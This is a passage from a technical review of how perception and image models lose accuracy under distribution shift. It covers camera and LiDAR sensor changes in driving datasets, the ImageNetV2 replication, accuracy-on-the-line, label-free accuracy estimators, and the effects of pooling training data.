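Detectors trained on SUV images lost an average of 18.5 points when tested on subcompact images. The sensor must be the cause here, because nothing else changed. The loss was about as large in the opposite direction, so neither set of cameras was simply better for training. Detectors trained and tested on the same car's images scored about 3.5 points lower on the subcompact than on the SUV, probably because other cars block more of the view from a low camera. The change of viewpoint therefore lowered scores several times as much as the poorer view did.

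Much of the loss was in position accuracy. The average error in locating detected objects grew by 0.34 m on the subcompact, and by 0.61 m for StreamPETR, which Kotb and colleagues later found was confined to its training camera's field of view.

BEVFormer and its single-frame version, BEVFormer-S, lost the least performance. Both keep a fixed grid of positions on the ground and use each camera's known position to find the matching part of its image. StreamPETR and PETR instead adjust a set of guesses about objects, and Embacher and colleagues suspect that these adjustments become fitted to the training cameras. Their explanation is plausible but untested. The BEVFormer models also received larger images than PETR, StreamPETR and BEVDet, which may have helped.

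Redrawing the training images from the subcompact's camera positions reduced the average loss from 18.5 points to 7.8. For each scene, a neural network learned a 3D model from the SUV's images, then rendered it from those positions. The original labels still applied, so nobody had to annotate new data.

BEVDet gained almost nothing from this, apparently because the redrawing itself introduced a difference that it could not handle. In one control, Embacher and colleagues redrew the SUV images from their original viewpoint, trained BEVDet on them and tested it on ordinary SUV images. It scored 24.6, compared with 44.2 after training on the ordinary images. The other detectors lost less from the redrawing than they gained from the right viewpoint.

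The method also requires 3D boxes around moving objects and about an hour and a half of computing per scene, or more than 1,000 hours for the 700 training scenes. Real streets may be harder to reconstruct than CARLA's.

### From a robotaxi to a bus

A company that adds a new type of vehicle to its fleet faces much the same problem with LiDAR. In *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) used real data from two vehicles in Japan, labelled under the same rules. The robotaxi had a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam units around it. The bus had 40-beam and 64-beam units at its front, rear and corners, because a single unit on the roof of a large box-shaped vehicle leaves blind spots along its sides.

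A detector trained on about 21,000 robotaxi frames scored 53.1 on the bus data, averaged over five classes. One trained on the bus's own frames scored 62.0, so training on the other vehicle's data lost 8.9 points. That loss is smaller than in many transfers between public datasets, even though the two LiDAR layouts have little in common.

The sensor may not be responsible for all of the loss. The robotaxi detector scored 11.4 points lower on the bus data than a detector trained on data from both vehicles, and a single class, buses, accounts for 10 of those points. The robotaxi detector scored 36.4 on buses, while the jointly trained detector scored 86.6. On pedestrians, the robotaxi detector did slightly better.

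Buses were also a weak class on the robotaxi's own test data, where adding the bus vehicle's data to the training set raised the score for buses from 49.7 to 66.4. The robotaxi frames may have contained too few buses, or too little variety among them, to learn from. Tanaka and colleagues collected both datasets in urban and suburban Japan, but they don't say that the two vehicles drove the same routes. Their result is therefore an upper estimate of the loss from the LiDAR layout, because differences between the routes could account for some of it.

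### Roadside cameras and roadside LiDAR

A camera on a traffic light or pole looks down on cars from an angle that a vehicle's camera never has. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) compares the two viewpoints in simulation. A camera-based detector trained on vehicle views had an AP for cars of 51 on other vehicle views and 0 on roadside views, where a detector trained on roadside views scored 67. The LiDAR detector trained on vehicle views had no such loss, scoring 65 on vehicle data and 100 on roadside data.

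A reasonable explanation for the contrast is that moving a camera changes the shape of a car in the picture, whereas a LiDAR records points in 3D, which software can rotate and shift into a common frame. But the size of the effect is doubtful. Most reported scores are exactly 0 or 100, which suggests very few test objects, and Hallyburton and colleagues call the results illustrative.

### The same LiDAR in another city

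Testing a model in a new place with a matching LiDAR shows how much loss remains without a change of sensor. Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, did this for segmentation, in which a model assigns every laser point to a class such as road or car. The score for a class is the IoU between the points the model assigns to it and the points that belong to it.

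One study tested models on ParisLuco3D, a set of scans recorded in Paris with a 32-beam LiDAR, the Velodyne HDL-32E. Some models had trained on nuScenes, which was recorded with the same sensor. Others had trained on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point, recorded with a 64-beam unit. The two training sets use different lists of classes, so the models' mean scores are not strictly comparable. Both lists include cars, so comparing scores for that class is fairer.

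| Method | Mean IoU, same LiDAR | Mean IoU, different LiDAR | Cars, same LiDAR | Cars, different LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | 32.5 | 33.3 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| SPVCNN | 32.1 | 31.5 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| CENet | 31.6 | 2.9 | 61.6 | 2.2 |
| HARP-NeXt | 28.7 | 18.8 | 64.4 | 38.4 |
| FRNet | 28.5 | 3.4 | 66.5 | 1.3 |
| Cylinder3D | 17.1 | 25.5 | 31.5 | 46.4 |
| KPConv | 11.4 | 22.1 | 8.3 | 39.8 |

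With the same model of LiDAR, the best mean score in Paris was only 32.5, achieved by MinkowskiNet, which had scored 73.5 on nuScenes. A different city, and rain in some of the Paris recordings, can evidently lower scores greatly even when the sensor stays the same. The exact size of this effect is unclear because there was no model trained on Paris data for comparison, and Paris may simply be a hard test set. For example, every method scored 0 for trailers there.

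When the LiDAR changed as well, the models' results diverged. CENet and FRNet almost stopped working. Both flatten the laser points into an image, typically with about one row per beam, so a model trained on 64 rows gets a very different image from a 32-beam sensor. HARP-NeXt also uses such an image, but its score fell less. MinkowskiNet sorts points into small 3D cells, which depend less on the number of beams, and its score for cars fell by only 8.6 points.

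KPConv and Cylinder3D did better with the different LiDAR. Abou Haidar and colleagues suggest that both methods rely on local shapes and benefited from SemanticKITTI's denser scans. This limits the conclusion from nuScenes that sensor quality matters mainly in testing. The two training sets also come from different places, so the difference between the columns isn't due only to the sensor.

A further test kept the scenes fixed and altered the scans to imitate other LiDAR hardware. The tested methods' scores fell by an average of 33 points on nuScenes and 15 on SemanticKITTI, whose denser scans have more laser returns to spare. CENet fell from 62.6 to 45.8 on the altered SemanticKITTI scans, still far above the 2.9 it scored in Paris. Either the simulated change is milder than a real change of LiDAR, or changing the sensor and the city together lowers scores by more than the sum of their separate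 effects.

### Resampling beams and richer supervision

Developers can prepare a model for sparser LiDAR by randomly removing beams or points from its training scans. This works when the training scans are denser than the target scans, but deleting beams from a 32-beam scan can't produce a 64-beam scan.

In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026) kept the input scans unchanged and added a training task. They combined successive scans of a street into a single dense map. From one scan, the network had to predict the class of every point in that map, including points on surfaces the scan had barely covered, and recognise the empty space the laser beams had passed through. The idea is that a network trained to reconstruct whole surfaces will depend less on one LiDAR's sampling pattern. Developers can drop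 the extra task after training, so the model runs as fast as before.

The table gives mean IoU over ten shared classes. The beam-removal results come from DGLSS, an earlier method that uses a different network with similar native scores.

| Transfer | Standard training | Richer supervision | Beam removal | Native model, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 | – | 74.7 |
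| Waymo → nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 69.7 |
| SemanticKITTI → nuScenes | 36.4 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 69.7 |
| SemanticKITTI → Waymo | 36.3 | 36.0 | 40.7 | 74.7 |
| nuScenes → SemanticKITTI | 48.7 | 47.2 | – | 61.1 |
| Waymo → SemanticKITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 61.1 |

Richer supervision recovered about a quarter of the loss in transfers between nuScenes and Waymo, in both directions, but slightly lowered the score in every transfer that involved SemanticKITTI. Beam removal recovered about a quarter of the loss in the transfer from SemanticKITTI to nuScenes, although the change of network may have contributed.

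The failures with SemanticKITTI suggest that the beam pattern is not the main obstacle. All three datasets differ in their LiDAR, so if it were, richer supervision should have helped there too. Rist and colleagues suspect the difference in scenes instead, since nuScenes and Waymo are mostly dense city streets while KITTI includes highways and less built-up areas. The labels also matter, since the same method improved SemanticKITTI → nuScenes from 28.3 to 32.5 with a slightly different grouping of classes.

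The 3DLabelProp method, which combines successive scans and feeds the result to the network, scored 42.7 with that grouping. The native model scored 71.2, so most of the loss remained.

A small amount of labelled data from the new vehicle recovered far more. Tanaka and colleagues trained their robotaxi detector further on a tenth of the bus data, which raised its score from 53.1 to 61.8, almost equal to the 62.0 of a detector trained on all the bus data alone. Using labels generated by another model instead lowered the score to 52.0. For KITTI → Waymo, ten labelled scenes also helped more than resizing the cars. Further training on target data can correct for the sensor, the size of the cars and the labelling rules together, so we can't tell from its success which of them caused the loss.

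## Does a better score on the original test set predict a better score on new data?

Developers usually choose between models by comparing their scores on a standard test set. Even if every model does worse on new data, that choice is sound as long as their ranking stays the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a replica of ImageNet's test set, to check whether it does.

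Recht and colleagues took candidate images from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had done, and used only uploads from a similar period. Paid workers picked out the images that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included images from the original test set, so the researchers could choose ten new images per class with matching selection frequencies. They then removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

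Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and with 10,000 test images, chance could explain only about one point of that. But the order of the models hardly changed. The leader slipped to third place, while AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line summarised the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The drop may have occurred because researchers had spent years tuning their models to the original test set. If so, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The slope of 1.11 means they gained slightly more. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every model's original score by about the same amount, which comparing models would not reveal.

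### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, using images that more workers had picked. The average selection frequency was 0.73 in the matched set, 0.85 in the second and 0.93 in the third. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively. All three sets contain correctly labelled images of the same classes, but changing the rule for choosing images changed average accuracy by up to 14 points. The scores of nearly all the neural networks developed since AlexNet differ by about as much.

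Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was biased. Votes from ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images, whereas the Flickr candidates included many poor ones, so a candidate with many votes was more likely than an ImageNet image to have got them by luck.

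Suppose workers pick clear images 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time, and that 80% of the original test images are clear, but only 30% of the candidates for the new test set are. Among images that exactly eight of ten workers picked, Bayes' rule implies that about 87% of those in the original set are clear, compared with 41% of the candidates. The observed selection frequency is 0.8 for both groups, but their true frequencies average 0.86 and 0.72. Matching on observed frequency therefore makes the new test set harder. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that, after correcting for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

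The correction greatly weakens the evidence that models fail on faithfully replicated data. It affects the finding about rankings much less, because every model was tested on the same harder images.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues (2021) also report strong correlations between many models' accuracy on the original test set and their accuracy on new data. The correlations hold for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose.

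To see the pattern, one plots each model as a point, with its original accuracy on one axis and its new accuracy on the other. The points usually lie closer to a straight line after a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into the matching position on a standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

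Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ). If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

After the probit transform, accuracy on any such test set is a linear function of the classifier's skill, s, so accuracies on two test sets are also linearly related. The paper stresses that this is an illustration, not a proven explanation. It assumes that one number describes a classifier's skill on both test sets, which fails when some classifiers rely on a shortcut that works on only one of them.

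### How to calculate effective robustness

A model can do better on new data simply because it is better overall. Effective robustness accounts for this: it is the model's accuracy on the new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its original score.

Recht and colleagues list original and new ImageNet accuracies for seven neural networks in their main table. A probit line fitted to those seven has u ≈ 0.95 and v ≈ −0.31. Now take a hypothetical model that scores 75% on the original test set and 68% on the new one:

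1. Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.67
2. 0.95 × 0.67 − 0.31 = 0.33
3. Φ(0.33) = 0.63, so the line predicts 63%
4. effective robustness = 68 − 63 = 5 points

Another model that scores 80% on the original test set and 69% on the new images has an effective robustness of about zero, because the line predicts 69%. It is still the more accurate of the two on the new images, so it is the better choice for a user who cares only about those images.

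Applying the probit transform before fitting the line can change whether a model appears to have effective robustness. Recht and colleagues also tested Fisher vectors, a method older than modern neural networks, which scored 35.1% on the original test set and 24.1% on the new one. The line fitted to untransformed accuracies predicts only 18.8% on the new set, which would give Fisher vectors more than 5 points of effective robustness. The probit line predicts 25%, so this apparent advantage disappears.

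Few models in the original study were far from the line. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to pixels, fell almost exactly on it. Models trained on web-scale datasets are the best-known exceptions, though the training data for some of them may have included similar images.

### When the line is a poor guide

A line fitted to models that range from 21% to 83% accuracy does little to predict which of two similar models will do better. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,000 designs of vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. Within a group of 1,000 designs, accuracy on the original test set varied by an average of 1.4 points, while accuracy on new data varied by an average of 3.8 points and by as much as 11.9. The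 designs that were best for their size on ImageNet were often not the best on the other versions. The designs in each group shared weights from one large network, so separately trained models might vary differently.

Accuracy on new data can also fall as accuracy on the original data rises. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a classifier could use an object's shape, which was a reliable cue, or its colour, which agreed with the label in training but had the opposite relation to it in the test. As the agreement between colour and label in training rose from 50% to 98%, training accuracy rose towards 99% and test accuracy fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

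That simulation varied the training data, but the same trade-off can arise between models trained on the same data. Suppose shape gives the right answer for 85% of images everywhere, while colour does so for 98% of the original images and 2% of the new ones. A model that follows colour on a share r of images, and shape on the rest, scores

original accuracy = 85 + 13r

new accuracy = 85 − 83r

With r = 0.5, the model scores 91.5% on the original images and 43.5% on the new ones. Each point gained on the original test set comes with a loss of more than six points on the new data, so the model with the best original score performs worst on the new data.

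Noisy labels can have a similar effect. When annotators mislabel some images, a flexible model can fit those mistakes only by using irrelevant details, and it may then make errors when those details change. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, cite work by Sanyal and colleagues showing that label noise combined with such details can make accuracy on the original and new data move in opposite directions. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Understanding Domain Generalization* reports adding label noise to synthetic and real datasets and finding no clear evidence that noise-robust training methods do better in general.

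Rubachev and colleagues saw a related pattern in tabular data, such as flight and weather records. On several tasks, adding training examples beyond roughly a million improved neural networks' scores on the original test set but worsened their scores on later or otherwise different records. This happened when the researchers tuned the networks on data like the training data. When they tuned on shifted data instead, scores on the new records generally held steady or improved.

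Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in medical images partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Relying on the tubes raises the model's score on a test set full of treated patients, but it can cause the model to miss patients who have not yet been treated. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks showed a similar trade-off between internal and external scores.

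### Does a clean line mean a poor benchmark?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared standard training with methods designed to make models generalise, using DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets. Surprisingly, carefully implemented standard training matched or beat the special methods. One could conclude that shortcuts seldom do much harm.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw a different conclusion. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

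1. A harmful shortcut raises accuracy on the original data and lowers it on data where the shortcut fails.
2. If a benchmark's new data make the shortcut fail badly enough, models that rely on it more will do better on the original test and worse on the new one. Accuracy on the line then disappears.
3. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show accuracy on the line.
4. These benchmarks therefore probably lack the kind of shift needed to expose shortcuts, and they are misspecified as tests of robustness to them.
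5. A high score on such a benchmark, for standard training or any other method, is not evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

In the colour example, if colour gives the right answer for q% of the new images, new accuracy is 85 + (q − 85)r, so the line slopes down only when q is below 85. Lowering q from 98 to 90 weakens the shortcut, but colour is still a better guide than shape. A benchmark can therefore weaken a shortcut and still give higher scores to models that rely on it more.

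Premise 4 is the most open to challenge. Models from AlexNet to modern networks vary enormously in general skill. If they all rely on a shortcut to about the same degree, a plot of their scores can form a clean rising line while the shortcut lowers every model's score on the new data by ten points. The line would show only that skill explains most of the differences between these models. One would have to compare models of similar skill that rely on the shortcut to different degrees to find out whether it lowers scores on the new data.

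A clean line relating original accuracy to new accuracy can also hide failures within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the new test set. A search like this is bound to turn up some groups by chance, but the images in these groups had recognisable content in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The result strengthens the warning about average scores, and it means that a benchmark with a clean line may contain images that would make a good test of whether models rely on shortcuts.

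Other work supports the distinction between benchmarks. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, where the new data contain kinds of image that were absent from training, from correlation shift, where a feature's relation to the label changes. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) lists CelebA, Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST (coloured handwritten digits) among datasets whose shortcuts shift strongly, and DomainBed among those with subtler shifts.

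Standard training does much worse on the datasets with strong shortcuts. A method in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) beat it by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on ColoredMNIST. The method learned from a small number of unlabelled target images, so the comparison isn't like for like. Several rival methods did no better than standard training, even on these datasets.

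A strong shortcut need not lead to poor scores on new data if the training data also include examples where it fails. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes versions of ColoredMNIST in which models did well on two groups of digits and badly on a third, where the link between colour and label was reversed. Adding another group with the reversed link to the training data brought the worst score much closer to the median.

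Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an established correlation. According to Stanford HAI's account, researchers should also avoid averaging results across benchmarks, since the average can hide the few that do test for shortcuts. ImageNetV2 is still a reasonable test of whether a classifier works on somewhat harder Flickr photographs.

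### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital or car maker often has plenty of new images but no labels for them. Several methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy from the images alone.

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels is to average its confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. If the average is 70%, the estimated accuracy is 70%. This works only if confidence matches accuracy on the new data, and models are often overconfident there.

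Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates a model's accuracy on new data by using labelled source data to set a confidence threshold. Suppose a model classifies 80% of the source images correctly, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 80% of all the source images. ATC then sets the threshold at 0.7. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 60% of the new images, ATC estimates its accuracy on them as 60%.

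Agreement-based methods estimate accuracy on new images from how often several models agree. For many shifts, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same probit line as their accuracy. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates on the original and new images, then use it to estimate each model's accuracy on the new images from its original accuracy. If agreement rates gave the ImageNetV2 line above, a model with 75% original accuracy would get an estimate of 63%.

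Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, measured the average error of such estimates. On CIFAR-10.1, a replication of CIFAR-10's test set, the error was 4.8 points for average confidence and 1.3 for ATC. On one set of Amazon reviews, ATC did worse, with an error of 5.9 points compared with 3.7 for average confidence. Liu and colleagues point out that ATC applies one threshold to every class, although the same confidence can be reliable for one class and unreliable for another. Their own method learns which patterns in the model's raw output scores accompany correct answers. It did better than ATC on the reviews but worse on artificially corrupted images.

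*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison, covering ten estimators, 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It tests how well each estimator ranks the models. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the ranking is exactly backwards. COTT, the third estimator shown, compares the mix of classes a model predicts on the new data with the mix of labels in the source data.

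| New test data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Estimators above 0.7 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 (replication) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam (new camera locations) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides, new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
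| Waterbirds (waterbirds on land) | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (X-rays of ill women) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Most estimators did well on artificial corruptions, the main test in earlier studies, and on NICO++, where the backgrounds change a lot but the relation between image and label changes little. The worst results came from the last three datasets, where the test images belong to a group for which a known shortcut fails. Yu and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause. Models that have learned to associate blond hair with women can be confidently wrong about blond men, and if they share the shortcut, they will also agree with one another.

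COTT's negative scores probably also arise because all the images in each of these three groups have the same correct label. A model that correctly labels every man in the CelebA group as blond predicts a very different mix of classes from the one in the source data, so COTT gives it a low estimate, while a model that gets many of them wrong can receive a higher one. Yu and colleagues tested five other estimators on single classes from a dataset without a strong shortcut, and most of the rankings were good. However, they left out methods that need a variety of labels, so their test cannot rule out this explanation for COTT.

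A perfect ranking doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. An estimator that overestimated every model's score by 20 points would still rank the models perfectly. Its estimates would be good enough for choosing a model, but not for deciding whether that model is safe to use.

### Why no estimator can be right for every shift

An estimator without target labels can use only the model, the labelled source data and the unlabelled new images. In the earlier example, swapping the "cat" and "dog" labels changes none of these, so it cannot change the estimate. However, a model that is right 90% of the time without the swap is right only 10% of the time with it. An estimate of 50% is off by 40 points in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them.

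Swapped labels are an extreme case, but the same problem arises whenever P(y | x), the probability of a label given an image, can change between datasets. Even if it cannot change, the source data may contain no images like the new ones, and so give no evidence of how to label them. KITTI, for example, has no night scenes.

Every method that estimates accuracy from unlabelled images depends on an assumption about the shift. ATC assumes that the share of images above its confidence threshold still matches the model's accuracy, and agreement-based methods assume that agreement and accuracy follow the same line. Unlabelled images cannot fully verify either assumption, but a small labelled sample can check the estimate directly. If a model is right on 60 of 100 randomly chosen target images, its accuracy on that target is 60%, give or take about 10 points at 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift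 has occurred.

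## Do larger training sets help on new datasets and sensors?

When a model does badly on new data, the usual remedy is to train it on more data. The added samples can come from the same conditions, come from a wider range of conditions (other cities, hospitals or cameras), or resemble the target more closely. How much doubling a training set helps on a new dataset depends greatly on which of these kinds of samples are added.

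### A floor that more samples don't lower

A model's error often falls with the number of training examples, n, roughly as

error = A · n^(−b) + c

where A and b are positive constants and c is a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. On the source's own test set, the floor comes from ambiguous images, wrong labels and the model's own limits. On a target dataset, it also includes the mismatch between source and target. Ten times as many scans from Karlsruhe would teach a detector the size of Karlsruhe's cars more precisely, but the cars in Phoenix would still be longer.

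A simple case in statistics shows why the number of conditions matters. Suppose a team wants the average of some quantity over all cities, and takes m samples in each of k cities. The cities' own averages vary around the overall one with a variance of 4, and samples within a city vary with a variance of 100. The team's estimate then has a variance of

4 / k + 100 / (k · m)

Five cities with 1,000 samples each give 4/5 + 100/5,000 = 0.82. Doubling the samples in those five cities only reduces this to 0.81. Ten cities with 500 samples each give 0.42, about half the original value, with the same total of 5,000 samples.

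Now suppose the team cares about one new city. If it uses data from other cities only to estimate the overall average, the variance can't fall below 4, however much data it has, because the new city differs from that average. With 100 samples from the new city itself, the variance is 100/100 = 1.

This is only an illustration, because neural networks learn far more than one average. The formula also assumes that the team picks cities at random, which developers seldom do. A sixth city much like the first five would add little.

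### The value of a foreign example

Torralba and Efros (2011) estimated how many native examples one foreign example is worth. They trained car detectors on increasing amounts of data from each dataset and looked for the value α at which n foreign examples gave the same AP as α · n native ones. When tested on PASCAL, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car. They estimated that raising AP by perhaps 10 points would take ten times PASCAL's 1,250 cars, or about 50,000 cars from LabelMe.

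All their values for foreign cars were below 1, and they depended on direction. A SUN09 car was worth 0.91 LabelMe cars, but a LabelMe car was worth only 0.41 SUN09 cars. On Caltech-101, cars from the other datasets were worth nothing. (Foreign data can also beat native data when the native set is poor, as web images of crowds did for pedestrians in Los Angeles.)

In these experiments, the logarithm of 1 − AP fell in a straight line against the logarithm of n, with no sign of a floor. But the training sets were small by today's standards. If foreign data do have a higher floor, α cannot stay constant. Suppose the error is 1/√n with native data and 1/√n + 0.05 with foreign data:

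- 100 foreign examples give an error of 15%, which 44 native examples would match, so α is 0.44.
- 10,000 foreign examples give 6%, which 278 native examples would match, so α is 0.03.
- Unlimited foreign examples give 5%, which 400 native examples would match.

A figure such as 0.26 therefore holds only near the dataset sizes at which someone measured it.

### When added datasets do harm

Adding data from other datasets to a training set can lower the score on the original dataset's test set. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, trained a separate car classifier on each of four datasets and another on all four combined. The separate classifiers averaged 74.3 on their own test sets. The pooled classifier averaged 69.9 and did worse on each test set, although its training data included all the examples used to train the separate classifiers.

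Their classifier was linear, so it gave each image feature one fixed weight, even when different datasets needed different weights. Khosla and colleagues then split the weights into a part shared by all datasets and a correction for each one. With the corrections, the average on the four test sets returned to 74.2. On datasets left out of training, the shared part alone beat plain pooling by an average of 2.8% across five kinds of object. A larger network can make such corrections internally if it detects which dataset an image comes from, but it can then also use the source as a shortcut.

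Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found signs of this in chest X-rays. They used nine diagnostic labels and four public datasets, treating each dataset as a hospital. For each pair of hospitals, they compared a network trained on the first with one trained on both, testing each network on images from both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, by hospital and by presence of disease, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group.

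Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). This is surprising because half of the test groups came from that hospital, so its data should have been as useful as any extra data could be. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined training set to the size of the original, so that only its variety had increased, accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

They blame the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the rest. Extra data nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often hurt with pneumonia. Pneumonia is harder to see, so the network may have relied more on the hospital.

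The absolute scores were low, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% for pneumonia. A different threshold for calling an image positive might have changed some comparisons. Discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but sometimes gave worse results than training on images from one hospital alone.

Small groups also make such comparisons noisy. In *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding data from three other hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital and lowered it from 75% to 50% at another, probably because of small samples.

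### Joint training on several LiDARs

Most of these tests used datasets that had also supplied training data. A stricter test is to exclude one dataset and its sensor from training, then see whether training on two others beats training on one. Rist and colleagues report the scores needed for this comparison in LiDAR segmentation. The table shows mean IoU with standard training.

| Dataset left out | Better of the two single sources | Both sources | Native model |
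|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | 49.2 | 52.0 | 61.1 |
| nuScenes | 43.4 | 52.7 | 69.7 |
| Waymo | 45.0 | 50.6 | 74.7 |

Adding a second source helped every time, but it closed only 19% to 35% of the gap to the native model. The largest gain came from adding SemanticKITTI to Waymo for a test on nuScenes. SemanticKITTI alone was a poor source, at 36.4, so it probably supplied something that Waymo lacked. But the second source also roughly doubled the number of scans, and no model was trained on twice as many scans from a single dataset, so the gain could be partly due to the extra scans.

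Training on all three datasets raised the score on SemanticKITTI from 61.1 to 63.6, but lowered it on nuScenes from 69.7 to 65.4 and on Waymo from 74.7 to 68.9. Rist and colleagues conclude that simply pooling data does not solve the problem.

Pooling worked better for the Japanese robotaxi and bus. A detector trained on data from both vehicles scored 63.3 on the robotaxi's data and 64.5 on the bus's, while detectors trained on each vehicle's data alone scored 58.6 and 62.0. The shared labelling rules probably made the data easier to combine. Tanaka and colleagues had no third vehicle to test on, so their result applies only to sensors included in the training data.

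### Motion transfers better than names

*UniFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested joint training on a different task, scene flow, in which a model estimates how each laser point moves between two successive scans. It trained three existing types of network on Argoverse 2, Waymo and nuScenes together, then tested them on TruckScenes, a dataset recorded mainly on highways from a truck with different LiDARs.

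The table compares these joint models with models trained on TruckScenes itself. The relative error is the fraction of an object's motion that the model misses, averaged so that all object types and speeds count equally. The absolute error is the average mistake for points on moving objects, in centimetres per scan.

| Network | Relative error, native | Relative error, joint | Absolute error, native | Absolute error, joint |
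|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSF | 0.453 | 0.435 | 15 | 104 |
| Flow4D (joint version larger) | 0.456 | 0.281 | 45 | 68 |
| ΔFlow | 0.402 | 0.283 | 16 | 46 |

On a vehicle and sensor they were not trained on, the joint models had lower relative error than the native ones, but all three joint models had higher absolute error. Li and colleagues prefer the relative measure because fast vehicles dominate the absolute one and hide mistakes about pedestrians. But a truck on a highway mostly has to track fast vehicles. At ten scans a second, an error of 46 cm per scan is a velocity error of 4.6 metres per second, compared with 1.6 for the native model.

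The joint models were trained mostly on city traffic. For objects moving faster than 72 km/h, the joint version of ΔFlow missed 43% of the motion. A Flow4D network trained on TruckScenes, which has the most fast objects, did best on fast objects in all the datasets. For fast objects, training on the right speeds evidently mattered more than training on data from the right sensor.

The sensor still made a difference. Flow4D trained on Waymo did almost as well on Argoverse 2 as the model trained on Argoverse 2 itself, with a relative error of 0.199 compared with 0.192, and Li and colleagues conclude that the density of laser points has little effect. But on nuScenes, which uses a sparse 32-beam LiDAR, the Waymo model had an error of 0.408, compared with 0.230 for the model trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes model also did badly on the denser datasets. The paper attributes this to the small number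 of labelled scans in nuScenes, but that can't explain why models with plenty of training data did badly on nuScenes.

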